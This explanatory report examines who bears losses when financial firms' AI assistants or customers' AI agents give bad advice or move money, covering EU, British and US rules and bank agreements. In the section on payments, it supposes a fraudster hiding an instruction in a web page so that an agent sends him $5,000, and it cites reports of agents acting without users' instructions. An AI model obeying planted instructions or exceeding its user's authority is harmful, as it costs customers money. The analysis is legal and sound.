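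South Korea's Financial Services Commission issued a guideline in June 2026 that comes closest to the pension example. Firms that use AI must still meet their legal duty to explain a product to the customer. *AI가 추천한 상품 이유는 알 수 없어요 그래도 책임은 져야죠* (Park and Seo, 2026) describes how Korean banks are working through hypothetical cases. In one, an AI explains a product's expected return in detail but leaves out the possible losses and the fee for cashing in early. An employee who did that could be guilty of mis-selling, and the banks assume they couldn't escape responsibility by blaming the AI. They have decided not to let AI set interest rates or loan limits for now. They are still working out which answers a person must check and when to shut a service down.

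The European Union has the most detailed legal requirement for human oversight. Article 14 of its AI Act requires developers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, overrule it and stop the system. Under Article 26, a bank or insurer that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Neither article requires a person to approve every ordinary financial decision.

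The high-risk list covers a narrow set of financial uses, including assessing whether a person is creditworthy, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. Insurance Business' *Generative AI poses governance dilemma for financial services, new report warns* mentions the insurance uses as an extra obligation for British insurers with EU clients. The list does not include car and home insurance, or chatbots that recommend an investment or a pension transfer. The duties for these high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027.

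### Does checking everything remove the benefit?

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, spoke about AI agents at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June 2026. CNA's *Agentic AI may require regulatory reform, BOE’s Breeden says* reports that she called relying on a person to check every action an agent takes "unlikely to be realistic". She called for more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability. Her speech was mainly about agents that trade or buy things on their own, as Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* shows, so it doesn't bear directly on an adviser signing letters.

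*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Risk.net, May 2026) reports regulators' warning that human oversight of individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, and that firms must make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process. One version of the article attributes this warning to executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, and another to executives from the Bank and IOSCO, the international body for securities regulators. The Bank's involvement is therefore clearer than that of either international body.

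The evidence on mistakes supports these officials. In the weak pension process, the AI made the error when it summarised the document, and the adviser could only have found it by checking that step, which he never saw. Some faults, such as advice that leans too heavily on one fact about the client, don't show up in any single letter. But responsibility for the whole process doesn't make individual approval unnecessary, because even a well-tested process with a 1% error rate can ruin somebody's retirement.

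Firms also question whether human control is practical. Bank of England (2026) summarises three meetings the Bank held with banks and insurers in late 2025. Several firms wanted to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do, because agents make it harder to keep a person in the loop. Paul Loftus, general counsel of the wealth manager St James's Place, writes that AI works at a pace no human oversight function can match (Loftus, in *Who is accountable when AI gets it wrong?*). Mondaq's *Cultures Reshaped By Automation* describes a trade-off between the speed of automation and the safety of human intervention. The argument is that there is little point in having the AI if someone has to check everything.

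Having an employee approve every reply is impractical for a customer chatbot, because it answers in seconds and customers would not wait for the review. Approving every step of an agent's work is also impractical. An agent that switches someone's bank account might open 40 web pages and forms along the way, and a person who had to approve all 40 would soon stop reading them. Asking for approval once, before the money moves, would protect the customer better.

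Professionals can check the AI drafts they sign and still save time. In the Los Angeles trial, students who checked every recommendation were more accurate than students without the assistant and worked about a quarter faster, even though checking took up some of the time the AI saved. Most firms also do not yet face the problem of agents acting too fast to check. In a Bank of England and FCA survey published in October 2026, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, but mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out (The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026)).

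Cost matters more than speed in these cases. In the earlier invented example of 10,000 recommendations, checking everything would cost about £93,000 if a careful check takes 14 minutes and a reviewer costs £40 an hour. If 3% of the recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those, the bank pays about £520 for each error it stops. If a better model is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers catch only 30% of its errors, the bank pays about £3,100 for each. Either price would be worth paying to stop the £6,000 exit fee, but not to stop a £30 mistake in a card refund.

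Firms that save this money by monitoring the AI's answers instead of approving them usually find a mistake after some customers have already acted on it. They then have to work out which customers received the same wrong answer, so they need to have kept a record of what the AI told each customer.

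## Who pays when a financial firm's own AI is wrong?

Once a firm has worked out which customers acted on a wrong answer, somebody has to bear their losses. If the answer came from the firm's own assistant, that is usually the firm, and blaming the software has not worked in the few cases decided so far. A customer is more likely to lose the argument over what the assistant actually said, or over whether it counted as advice. (Payments made by a customer's own AI agent come under different rules.)

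Park and Seo describe another hypothetical case that Korean banks are working through. A cautious customer in their sixties asks a bank's AI assistant for something that pays slightly more than a deposit. The assistant recommends a derivative, whose value depends on something else, such as a share index, and which can lose much of the money invested. Suppose the customer invests £20,000 and gets back £14,000 a year later. A deposit paying 4% would have grown to £20,800, so the customer is £6,800 worse off. The amount they can recover depends on the country and on whose assistant made the recommendation.

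### Air Canada's chatbot

The ruling lawyers cite most often on this question is about an airline. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that Moffatt could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The reply linked to a page on the same site that said the opposite. Moffatt paid CA$1,630.36 for two flights, applied within a week and got nothing, although Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

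In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He applied the ordinary test for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a customer to show that the company owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the company was careless in making it, that the customer reasonably relied on it, and that a loss followed. Moffatt met every part of the test. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. He awarded Moffatt the difference between the fares paid and the reduced fares, CA$650.88, plus interest and fees.

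The bank customer could make a similar claim if the assistant had said that the product was as safe as a deposit. If it had correctly said that the product might pay more and that its value could fall, the recommendation would be just as bad, but the customer would struggle to point to a false statement. *Moffatt* applies more readily to false statements than to unsuitable advice. It is closer to another of the Korean cases, in which an assistant overstates how much the bank will lend, and the customer signs a contract for a house and loses the down payment.

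The ruling has other limits. The tribunal hears claims of up to $5,000, according to Lerners' *It was my chatbot not me*, so the bank customer's loss would be too large for it. Its decisions do not bind courts, even in Canada. Rivers decided the case from written submissions, and the employee who represented the airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked. He did not examine how Air Canada had built or tested the software before finding that it had not taken reasonable care, and a bank with good testing records could have a stronger defence. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected it.

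Canadian lawyers have reacted to the case with restraint. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as a small step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* doubts that small claims courts will set the rules on companies' liability for AI.

### What later cases add

A higher court has since rejected the same defence. A German cosmetic clinic's chatbot told visitors that its two managing doctors were specialists in aesthetic medicine and in plastic surgery, titles they did not hold. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic to stop (Eckert, *Liability for AI*, 2026). The court held the doctors responsible for the chatbot's statements regardless of the data behind them, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). DLA Piper sees signs of a trend towards holding companies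 strictly liable for what their website chatbots tell consumers, meaning liable even if they were careful. Two cases are weak evidence of a trend. In the German case, a consumer organisation also sought an order to stop misleading advertising, so nobody had to prove a loss, and the court gave permission to appeal.

The closest decision on a bank comes from the Netherlands, where a customer of the online bank bunq lost her claim for €8,159.66. She had wanted to stop a dubious company from taking money out of her current account. The bank's chatbot gave her several options, including blocking the company and moving her balance to a savings account. She chose the savings account, which allowed only two withdrawals a month, and for more than two months she could not access all of her money.

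Kifid (2026), the Dutch complaints body for financial services, rejected the claim in March. According to the chat log, the chatbot told her straight after suggesting the savings account that she had two withdrawals left that month. Kifid treated this as a warning from the bank and held that she bore the risk of not taking it in. Bunq does not appear to have tried to disown its chatbot. Kifid also held that the customer, not the bank, had decided to move the money. The EU's rules on automated decisions therefore did not apply, and they would probably not help the customer with the derivative either.

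Moffatt's screenshot and bunq's log decided their respective cases. The bunq customer won on a side issue because the bank could not show that it had sent her the password to a document she had requested. The warning in the log was rather indirect, since it told her that two withdrawals remained that month, not that the account always has a limit. If Kifid's approach became common, a bank could defend much poor guidance by having its chatbot add a line about the drawbacks. Investment advice is different because a warning does not make an unsuitable product suitable.

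### The European Union: the firm must check suitability

An EU customer's best argument hardly depends on whether the firm used AI. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires a firm that gives investment advice to make sure its recommendation suits the client. Under Article 54 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016), the firm is responsible for the suitability check, and using an electronic system does not reduce that responsibility. Britain kept the sentence on electronic systems when it left the EU.

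The firm has to check that the product meets the client's objectives, including their tolerance for risk, and that the client could afford the possible losses and has the knowledge to understand the risks. It must collect the information it needs to judge this, and it may not recommend anything if it lacks that information or if nothing it offers is suitable. A retail client who is given a recommendation also receives a written suitability report.

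The derivative fails the first check, because a cautious customer asked for something close to a deposit. If the assistant asked no questions about income, savings or experience, the bank broke the rules before it named a product. The customer doesn't have to show how the model went wrong or that any sentence was false, which makes this a much better claim than one modelled on *Moffatt*.

A firm may rely on what clients tell it unless the information is obviously wrong or out of date, but it must also take reasonable steps to make sure the information is reliable, such as looking for inconsistencies. The bank might point out that the customer ticked a box accepting more risk, but a single tick is weak support for a derivative when the same customer has just asked for something like a deposit. One follow-up question, which made the advice more consistent in Bakshi and colleagues' tests, could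 have settled which answer to believe.

ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, told firms in *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) that their management remains responsible whether people or AI tools make the decisions. ESMA expects firms to tell clients when they are dealing with AI, to check the accuracy of information before and after it reaches clients, and to keep records of how they use AI and of related complaints. The statement also covers employees who use public tools such as ChatGPT without their managers' knowledge. If a bank adviser pasted a customer's request into a public chatbot and passed on the answer, the bank would still be responsible.

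A bank's most promising defence is that it never gave advice. MiFID II's suitability rules apply to a personal recommendation, which the firm presents as right for that client or bases on their circumstances. If the assistant merely described several products and the customer picked a complex one, such as a derivative, the firm must check only whether the customer has the knowledge and experience to understand the risks, and warn them if not. The customer can ignore the warning and buy. The log would then matter as much as it did in the bunq case, and the customer could easily lose.

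A client who wins the argument about advice may still not be compensated in some EU countries. MiFID II largely leaves national law to decide when a breach entitles the client to compensation, and national complaints bodies have different powers. Kifid's ruling on bunq was binding because both sides had agreed beforehand to be bound by it. EU lawmakers have agreed a wider reform of the rules for retail investors, but most of it will probably not apply until about the second quarter of 2029, according to Linklaters' *EU Retail Investment Strategy*.

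### Britain: the ombudsman

The same customer has an easier route in Britain, where the dispute over what counts as advice matters less. The suitability rules apply there too, but so does the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm and to help customers make informed decisions, whether or not the firms give advice. A bank can foresee that somebody who asks for something slightly better than a deposit doesn't want to lose nearly a third of their savings. If the assistant was offering targeted support, its suggestion must at least suit the group of customers the bank had placed this one in.

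Customers can't sue for a breach of the Consumer Duty alone, because the FCA chose not to allow it. They can sue under section 138D of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 for a breach of the suitability rules, but few would go to court over £6,800 when the Financial Ombudsman Service is free.

The customer first complains to the bank, which normally has eight weeks to reply. After the bank's final answer, the customer has six months to go to the ombudsman. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable, taking account of the law and the FCA's rules. For unsuitable investments, compensation is usually enough to put the customer where suitable advice would have left them, so a customer who won this case could expect close to the £6,800. If the customer accepts the decision, the bank must pay, up to a limit that rises with inflation and was £445,000 for complaints referred in the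 year from April 2025.

The bank cannot avoid this liability through the small print of its app. Under the FCA's conduct rules for investment business, a firm must not try to exclude or restrict any duty or liability it owes a client under the regulatory system. A notice that "this assistant can make mistakes" may be sensible, but it does not shift the loss to the customer. Outside investment business, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 makes unfair terms in consumer contracts unenforceable, but the result is less certain because the customer has to argue that the particular term is unfair.

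If the bank had gone bust, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme could pay instead. Its limit for investment claims has been £85,000 per person since 2019. The scheme covers losses from a failed firm's bad advice, but not from a suitable investment that did badly.

This route is largely untested for AI. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) told the Mills Review in February that it was receiving very few complaints about firms' use of AI. One complaint it has published, *DRN-5841033*, concerns a Santander customer who could not get his own credit card number from the bank's chatbot or automated phone line. That complaint was about service, so the likely outcome for bad AI advice has to be inferred from how the ombudsman treats bad human advice. Complaints may also be few because customers don't realise that an answer was wrong or that AI produced it.

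The ombudsman has asked the FCA to set clear expectations that firms will explain how AI contributed to an outcome, and to clarify what records they must keep. Without a record, an investigator could not tell whether the assistant had recommended the derivative or only mentioned it. Asking the assistant again wouldn't help much, because its answer might change.

Complainants are also using AI. From a small sample, the ombudsman estimated that AI had contributed to up to 35% of the replies it received to its initial assessments. Some of these were clearer, but others cited laws and past decisions that did not exist, and staff had to check them. Professional representatives, who may take up to 30% of any award, have sent responses of about 200 pages to provisional decisions of six to eight pages.

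### The United States: strong duties, private arbitration

In the United States, the duty depends on which company runs the assistant, because banks usually sell investments through a related adviser or broker. An investment adviser owes its clients a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, so it must serve the client's best interest, give advice that fits the client's goals, and avoid conflicts of interest or disclose them fully. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, confirmed in 2017 guidance that this duty also applies to automated "robo-advisers".

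Brokers have been subject to Regulation Best Interest since June 2020. A broker recommending an investment to a retail customer must have a reasonable basis to believe the recommendation is in that customer's best interest, and may not put its own interest first. Recommending the derivative to a cautious customer would be hard to defend under either rule.

But neither rule lets the customer sue for the $6,800. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that clients can use the Advisers Act to cancel an advisory contract and recover fees, but not to claim damages for bad advice. The SEC created no right to sue under Regulation Best Interest. Customers therefore bring claims under state law, such as negligence or breach of fiduciary duty, and use the federal standards as evidence of what the firm should have done.

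An adviser's contract may also include a hedge clause, which limits the adviser's liability, for example to cases of gross negligence. The Advisers Act voids any term by which a client waives the adviser's compliance with the Act, and securities law does the same for brokers. In 2019 the SEC added that a retail contract could rarely, if ever, properly include a hedge clause that appears to remove claims the client cannot legally waive. Clients may believe such a clause and never complain. In January 2022 the SEC fined the adviser Comprehensive Capital Management $50,000 over one. A term telling clients that they rely on the firm's AI entirely at their own risk could mislead them in the same way.

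Even with these protections, firms can choose where a dispute is heard. Since a 1987 Supreme Court decision, brokers have been able to enforce arbitration agreements with customers, and most brokerage contracts include one. FINRA, the brokers' regulator, runs the arbitration. For claims of $50,000 or less, a single arbitrator normally decides from the documents alone unless the customer asks for a hearing. A decision on documents suits a case that depends on a chat log. Clients of investment advisers may instead have to use a private arbitration service, whose fees can take up much of a $6,800 claim. A 2023 SEC report estimated that about 61% of registered advisers with retail clients required arbitration.

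Arbitrators usually don't have to give reasons, and their awards bind only the parties, so even if American customers start winning money over bad AI advice, few of those cases will set precedents. As of June 2026, DLA Piper had found no American decision like the Canadian and German ones. The United States also has no general equivalent of the British ombudsman, and the fund that protects customers of failed brokers does not cover bad advice.

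When an assistant makes a mistake about a bank's own accounts or loans, the investment rules don't apply, so the customer relies on general consumer law and contract law. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has warned that badly built chatbots could lead banks to break the law, according to Kiplinger's *AI ChatBots Create Risks, Frustration for Bank Customers, Report Says*. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article in a Syracuse University law journal, argues that the law of agency should bind companies to their chatbots' promises. That law can bind a business to promises its agent seems to have the power to make, and customers can't tell which of a chatbot's promises the company has authorised. A court might not need this theory, since it could follow Rivers and treat the chatbot's words as the company's own.

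California went further in 2025 by enacting AB 316, which bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute what caused the loss, whether it was foreseeable and how much the customer was at fault.

### The new Product Liability Directive

A new EU Product Liability Directive will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It looks promising for victims of faulty AI because it expressly treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove.

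The directive does very little for the customer with the derivative, because it compensates only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of personal data files. The customer has lost only money, and the directive's introductory text lists this kind of loss, known as pure economic loss, among those that do not trigger liability under it. The maker of a faulty assistant might owe compensation if it deleted the customer's files, but the directive would provide nothing if the assistant's bad advice lost the customer a third of their savings.

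A second obstacle may be that the introductory text also says information is not a product. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice held that printing a harmful health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. A customer could argue that a chatbot's purpose is to produce answers, so a wrong answer is a defect in the software. No court has settled that question, but it hardly matters for money losses, since the claim would fail on the type of damage.

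The directive leaves the customer's other claims against the bank intact. The directive matters more for claims against AI developers, where strict liability would have been most useful, and the Commission has withdrawn its separate proposal for an AI Liability Directive. India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 also excludes economic loss from product liability, according to *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026). Kumar and colleagues think a customer misled by a chatbot about refunds could still complain of deficient service, though perhaps not if the service was free.

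### The same answer from a general-purpose chatbot

Suppose the customer had typed the same question into ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, received the same recommendation and bought the derivative through an online broker. The £6,800 loss would be the same, but almost none of the protections described so far would apply.

The FCA's view is that general-purpose chatbots don't give regulated advice, so no suitability rule applies. The Financial Ombudsman Service says that advice from AI platforms falls outside its remit, and its chief operating officer tells consumers the same in *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* (Harris, 2026). Even if a court found that the chatbot had given regulated advice, the developer would not be an authorised firm, so the ombudsman and the compensation scheme would normally still be unavailable. The broker that sold the derivative would have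 only the lighter duties that apply when a customer chooses a product without advice. Of the people surveyed for Mills, 67% were worried about a lack of protection if something goes wrong.

The customer's contract with the developer offers little help. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms that six services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, offered European consumers in November 2025. None assured accuracy, and all disclaimed warranties, for both paying and free users. The terms also made users solely responsible for keeping outputs within the provider's rules. The terms may have changed since.

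Pandit and colleagues argue that several of these terms may be unfair under EU consumer law, in which case a court would disregard them. But removing a disclaimer does not by itself create a duty to give good financial advice, and the customer would still have to show that the developer had one. In English law, a person who loses only money through a careless statement usually has to show that the speaker took responsibility for it. The leading case, *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), concerned a bank that gave a favourable credit reference "without responsibility". The House of Lords said that a careless statement could in principle lead to liability, but the claimant lost because of that disclaimer. A developer that tells users in its terms not to rely on its AI's answers is in a similar position, unless a court finds the wording unfair.

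In China, a general-purpose chatbot gave a user named Liang the wrong location for a university campus and offered him 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong. He sued, and the Hangzhou Internet Court found that the developer owed him nothing, according to Li (2026) in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*. DLA Piper describes US lawsuits against AI companies over mental health harm and defamation, but none over financial advice.

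The two settings are becoming harder for customers to tell apart. Some financial firms have put their own apps inside ChatGPT, and Mills warns that after a bad outcome customers may not know whether the firm, the AI developer or the platform is responsible. The bank's duties should apply if its app recommended the derivative inside ChatGPT, but probably not if the chatbot recommended it first and the app only took the order, even though the customer would have seen one continuous conversation.

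### How firms and suppliers split the loss

Banks often buy their assistants from software suppliers, who may build them on a large developer's model. The bank's contract with the supplier determines how much of a loss the bank can pass on. It usually caps what the supplier will pay and sometimes includes an indemnity, a promise to cover a particular kind of loss. Lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Supplier AI use 'requires new approaches to liability and risk allocation'* recommend that banks consider asking for more protection for AI, because one fault can affect many customers at once and can go unnoticed for longer. Suppliers may argue that AI is just another part of their technology and that the normal cap should apply. A common compromise is a "super-cap", a higher limit for certain losses.

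Suppose the bank's assistant gave the same bad recommendation to 2,000 customers, who lost £6,800 each, or £13.6 million in total. If the contract capped the supplier's liability at a normal £2 million, the bank would bear at least £11.6 million. With a super-cap of £5 million for AI failures, it would bear at least £8.6 million. The supplier might recover nothing from the developer of the underlying model, because developers' terms frequently disclaim liability for accuracy. Pinsent Masons warns that suppliers may pass these limits on to the bank unless the bank negotiates.

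None of this should change what the customer receives. The suitability duty belongs to the firm that gave the advice, so the bank owes each customer £6,800 whether it recovers all of that from its supplier or none. The customer did not choose the supplier, cannot see the contract and has no say in the cap. Korean banks are still debating whether the executive for sales or the one for consumer protection should answer for a bad recommendation, and whether to treat it as an IT failure or a fault in the model. Customers should not have to wait for a bank to settle such arguments, because the bank created the problem.

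The contract can affect customers indirectly if losses bankrupt the firm. A small investment adviser whose supplier accepts no liability could fail under claims that a large bank would absorb. British customers would then turn to the compensation scheme, while many American customers would be left with unpaid awards.

### Who pays, by setting

| Setting | Who pays | Route to redress |
|---|---|---|
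| EU firm's assistant recommends an unsuitable investment | The firm, though national law decides when a breach leads to compensation | Complaint to the firm, then a national complaints body or a court |
| British firm's assistant does the same | The firm, or the compensation scheme if the firm has failed | Complaint to the firm, then the free ombudsman; court is possible |
| American adviser's or broker's assistant does the same | The firm, if the customer proves a claim under state law | Usually arbitration |
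| Any firm's assistant gives a wrong fact, such as a fee or loan limit | Usually the firm, if the customer reasonably relied on it and can prove what it said | Complaint to the firm, then an ombudsman where there is one, or a court |
| A supplier's model causes the firm's error | The firm pays the customer, then recovers what its contract allows | The same as for the firm's other errors |
| A general-purpose chatbot gives the bad advice | In practice, the customer | A court claim with uncertain prospects; no ombudsman or compensation scheme |

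## Who pays when a customer's AI agent moves money?

Customers who follow a chatbot's bad advice still send the money themselves. With an AI agent, they may learn of a payment only after it has been made, and the bank may not know that software gave the instruction. In October and November 2026, several large American banks told customers that they would bear the loss from an agent's mistakes. Federal law limits how far a bank can hold customers to that, but Congress passed the main statute in 1978 and it is hard to apply to AI agents.

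### What eight banks did

News reports often treated three separate measures as one. Some banks block outside agents from logging in or sending payments. Many allow read-only access, which lets an agent see balances and spending but not move money. Most of the eight banks also treat whatever an agent does as authorised by the customer. This doesn't stop payments, but it means that, in the bank's view, the customer bears the loss.

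The changes followed Meta's American launch of Muse in September. The first came on 13 October, according to the law firm Hunton (2026), when Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, said the bank would not let outside agents act inside customers' accounts. Citi and the broker Charles Schwab said on 16 October that they also kept such agents out. Bank of America is limiting agents until it has worked out who is liable for the payments they make, according to The Paypers (2026).

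Smaller banks followed. EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* reports that PNC's new agreement bars outside agents from making transactions unless the bank specifically permits them. Citizens and Ally warned that customers would be responsible. Ally told customers by email that an AI service could misunderstand instructions or take unintended actions, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).

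| Bank | When | Outside agents that move money | Read-only access | Who bears the loss, in the bank's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Announced 13 October; agreement revised later | Blocked | Yes | The customer |
| Bank of America | Interview 14 October; warning 27 October | Limited for now | Yes | A customer who shared a login |
| Citi | Statement 16 October; agreement changed in November | Not permitted | Limited | The customer |
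| Charles Schwab | 16 October | Blocked | Yes, with new connections in development | No new rule reported |
| Wells Fargo | 24 November | Allowed at the customer's risk | Yes | The customer |
| PNC | December | Prohibited without PNC's permission | Not reported | The customer |
| Citizens | November | Warning | Not reported | The customer |
| Ally | November | Warning | Not reported | The customer |

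### The wording of the agreements

Reports differ on when JPMorgan Chase's revised agreement takes effect. Hunton gives 1 January 2027, while More gives 27 October 2026 in *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*. The most controversial part was already in the 18 March version of JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), which allowed the bank to rely on an agent's actions "as if they were taken by you personally". The customer had to monitor the agent and was responsible if it misread an instruction or exceeded its authority. More reports that the revision also prohibits outside services from using customers' login details.

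Citi (2026) added a section on outside agents to its online agreement in November. The section cautions customers against using them but does not forbid it, even though Citi had already announced that it doesn't let agents log in. If a customer gives an agent their password, Citi will treat everything the agent does as authorised, including its errors. It will do the same if the password leaks and a stranger uses it. Another section already lets Citi treat any login with the customer's password as authorised, no matter who logs in.

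The new section does not apply to AI tools that Citi itself provides. Elsewhere in the agreement, Citi accepts liability, with some exceptions, if it fails to complete a transfer in the correct amount. If a Citi assistant sent $5,000 instead of $500, the customer would therefore have a good argument that the bank owed her the difference, whereas Citi would treat the payment as hers if Muse made the same mistake.

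Wells Fargo's terms, in force since 24 November, let customers use outside agents "at your own risk", as Hunton reports. The bank may treat an agent's requests as if they came from the customer, according to its summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026). Customers must withdraw an agent's permission in time and keep proof that they did so. JPMorgan Chase's March agreement already required customers to produce proof on request, although a Swedish article, Realtid's *Bankerna*, relays American Banker's view that Wells Fargo seemed to be the first bank to tie liability to such proof.

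The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) had a similar rule for people. A customer who appointed a relative or bookkeeper to use an account was responsible for that person's transactions, even unintended ones, unless the law prohibited it. But the appointed person got a separate username, and the customer could limit them to viewing the account. An agent that logs in with the customer's own password has no such limits.

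On 27 October, Bank of America warned customers never to share a password with an AI tool and said that anyone who does is "responsible for activity resulting from that access". This was advice, and More does not report a new contract term to that effect.

### What Regulation E protects

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its detailed rules, Regulation E, protect people who use personal accounts electronically. They cover debit cards, bank transfers and payment apps, but not business accounts or purchases of shares through a broker, so they don't apply when an agent buys the wrong shares at Schwab. Banks also treat most wire transfers as outside the Act, a reading that New York's attorney general has challenged in a lawsuit against Citibank. A separate law covers credit cards.

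A transfer is unauthorised under Regulation E if someone other than the customer initiated it without actual authority and the customer received no benefit from it. But it does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave that person the "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of getting into the account, unless the customer has told the bank that the person no longer has permission.

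The regulation's official commentary applies this to relatives and co-workers. If a customer lends her brother a debit card to withdraw $100 and he takes $1,000, she bears the full loss. But if a thief tricks her into revealing the card's code, the law does not treat her as having given him access, so his withdrawals are unauthorised.

How much the customer loses on an unauthorised transfer depends on how quickly she reports it. If she tells the bank within two business days of learning that someone has stolen her card or password, she loses at most $50. After that the limit is $500. If she doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, she can also lose whatever the thief takes after the 60 days, provided the bank shows that an earlier report would have stopped it. Carelessness does not raise these limits, even if she wrote her PIN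 on the card.

The bank must investigate when a customer reports an error. It normally has ten business days to do so, or 45 days if it returns the disputed money in the meantime. In court, the bank has to prove that the customer authorised the transfer. Citi's statement that it has no obligation to investigate an agent's actions can't remove these duties for personal accounts.

A contract also cannot take away any other right that the Act gives. In 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said that banks could not rely on terms that removed Regulation E's protection from customers who had shared account details with a third party. It acknowledged that a customer might have given the third party real authority. A bank could argue that its new terms only record the authority the customer gave and so waive no rights. That argument is plausible for payments the agent's maker was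 allowed to make, but not for payments made by a thief.

### Three payments that go wrong

Suppose a customer gives an outside agent her bank password and asks it to pay a roofer $500.

In the first case, the agent misreads the request and sends the roofer $5,000 instead of $500. The customer will probably bear the $4,500 difference. If the law treats the agent's maker as someone to whom she gave her password, the maker has exceeded its authority, just as the brother did. Her lawyer could argue that the exception doesn't apply because software is not a person. But a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the customer initiated it. If no such person did, she made the payment herself with a faulty tool, and she still bears the loss.

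Some lawyers think banks are more exposed than this suggests. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns banks that they may unwittingly take on the risk of agents' mistakes. He notes that Regulation E also lists an "incorrect" transfer among the errors a customer can report. The bank would answer that it carried out exactly the instruction it received, which seems the better reading. Lande also expects disputes over the benefit test. If an agent buys 260 chicken nuggets, for example, a customer who wants a refund has to show that she received no benefit from them. Our customer can at least ask the roofer for the money back, since a local tradesman is easier to find than a thief.

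In the second case, a fraudster hides an instruction in a web page that the agent reads, and the agent sends him $5,000. The law is least clear here. The bank would argue that the agent made the payment with a password the customer had given it, and that the payment would normally count as authorised if the fraudster had tricked her into sending the money herself. She would argue that the fraudster initiated the transfer through the agent, and that she never gave him access to anything. Her argument is stronger if he took control of the agent than if he fooled it with a fake invoice, because fooling the agent is more like fooling the customer.

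In the third case, the agent's maker leaks her password and a thief uses it to take $5,000. Her position is strong because the thief is a person, he had no authority, she received no benefit and she gave her password to the maker, not to him. If she reports the theft within two business days of learning about it, she should lose at most $50, and the bank should refund the other $4,950. Citi's term treats this payment as authorised, but that seems unlikely to survive the ban on waiving rights. The agreement's exception for applicable law is attached to the sentence about agents' errors, not the one about leaks. Her position would be weaker if the maker had deliberately passed the password to another company that was working on her request.

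Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked in American Banker what happens if a customer can prove that she told an agent to stop and it carries on. Under Regulation E, the agent's later payments are unauthorised if the customer also told the bank, but the bank can still hold her responsible if she only changed a setting in the agent's app. The regulation requires her to notify the bank but not to keep documents, so Wells Fargo's demand for proof goes further than the law, though keeping a record is still sensible.

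Courts may be slow to settle these questions. JPMorgan Chase's March agreement sends most disputes about its digital services, apart from small claims, to private arbitration and bars customers from suing as a group. Customers can opt out of arbitration only within 60 days of accepting the agreement.

### Security or cheap deposits?

The banks' main argument is that they can't tell an agent from its owner. Hunton explains that an agent that logs in with the customer's password has all the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate record of what it did. Customers also undermine the second security check, such as a code sent to a phone, if they pass the code to the agent. Criminals can then pretend to be a legitimate agent or manipulate a real one. More reports that Dimon has warned customers who use outside agents that "There's a liability transfer".

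There is little evidence of large losses so far. Axios reported in October that some agents had phoned bank call centres or appeared to act without their users' instructions, but IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that the reports don't establish widespread unauthorised transfers. Schwab blocks agents' attempts to move money 10 to 20 times a week according to Hunton, or dozens of times a week according to PYMNTS. Either figure is tiny for a broker with tens of millions of accounts. Blocking agents early is still reasonable, because the number of customers using them could grow quickly.

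Critics suspect that the banks also want to protect cheap deposits. American checking accounts pay about 0.1% on average, while an agent could move idle cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. On $5,000, that is $5 of interest a year against at least $165. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, according to The Paypers. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimated that paying 3% on all of it would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined annual earnings.

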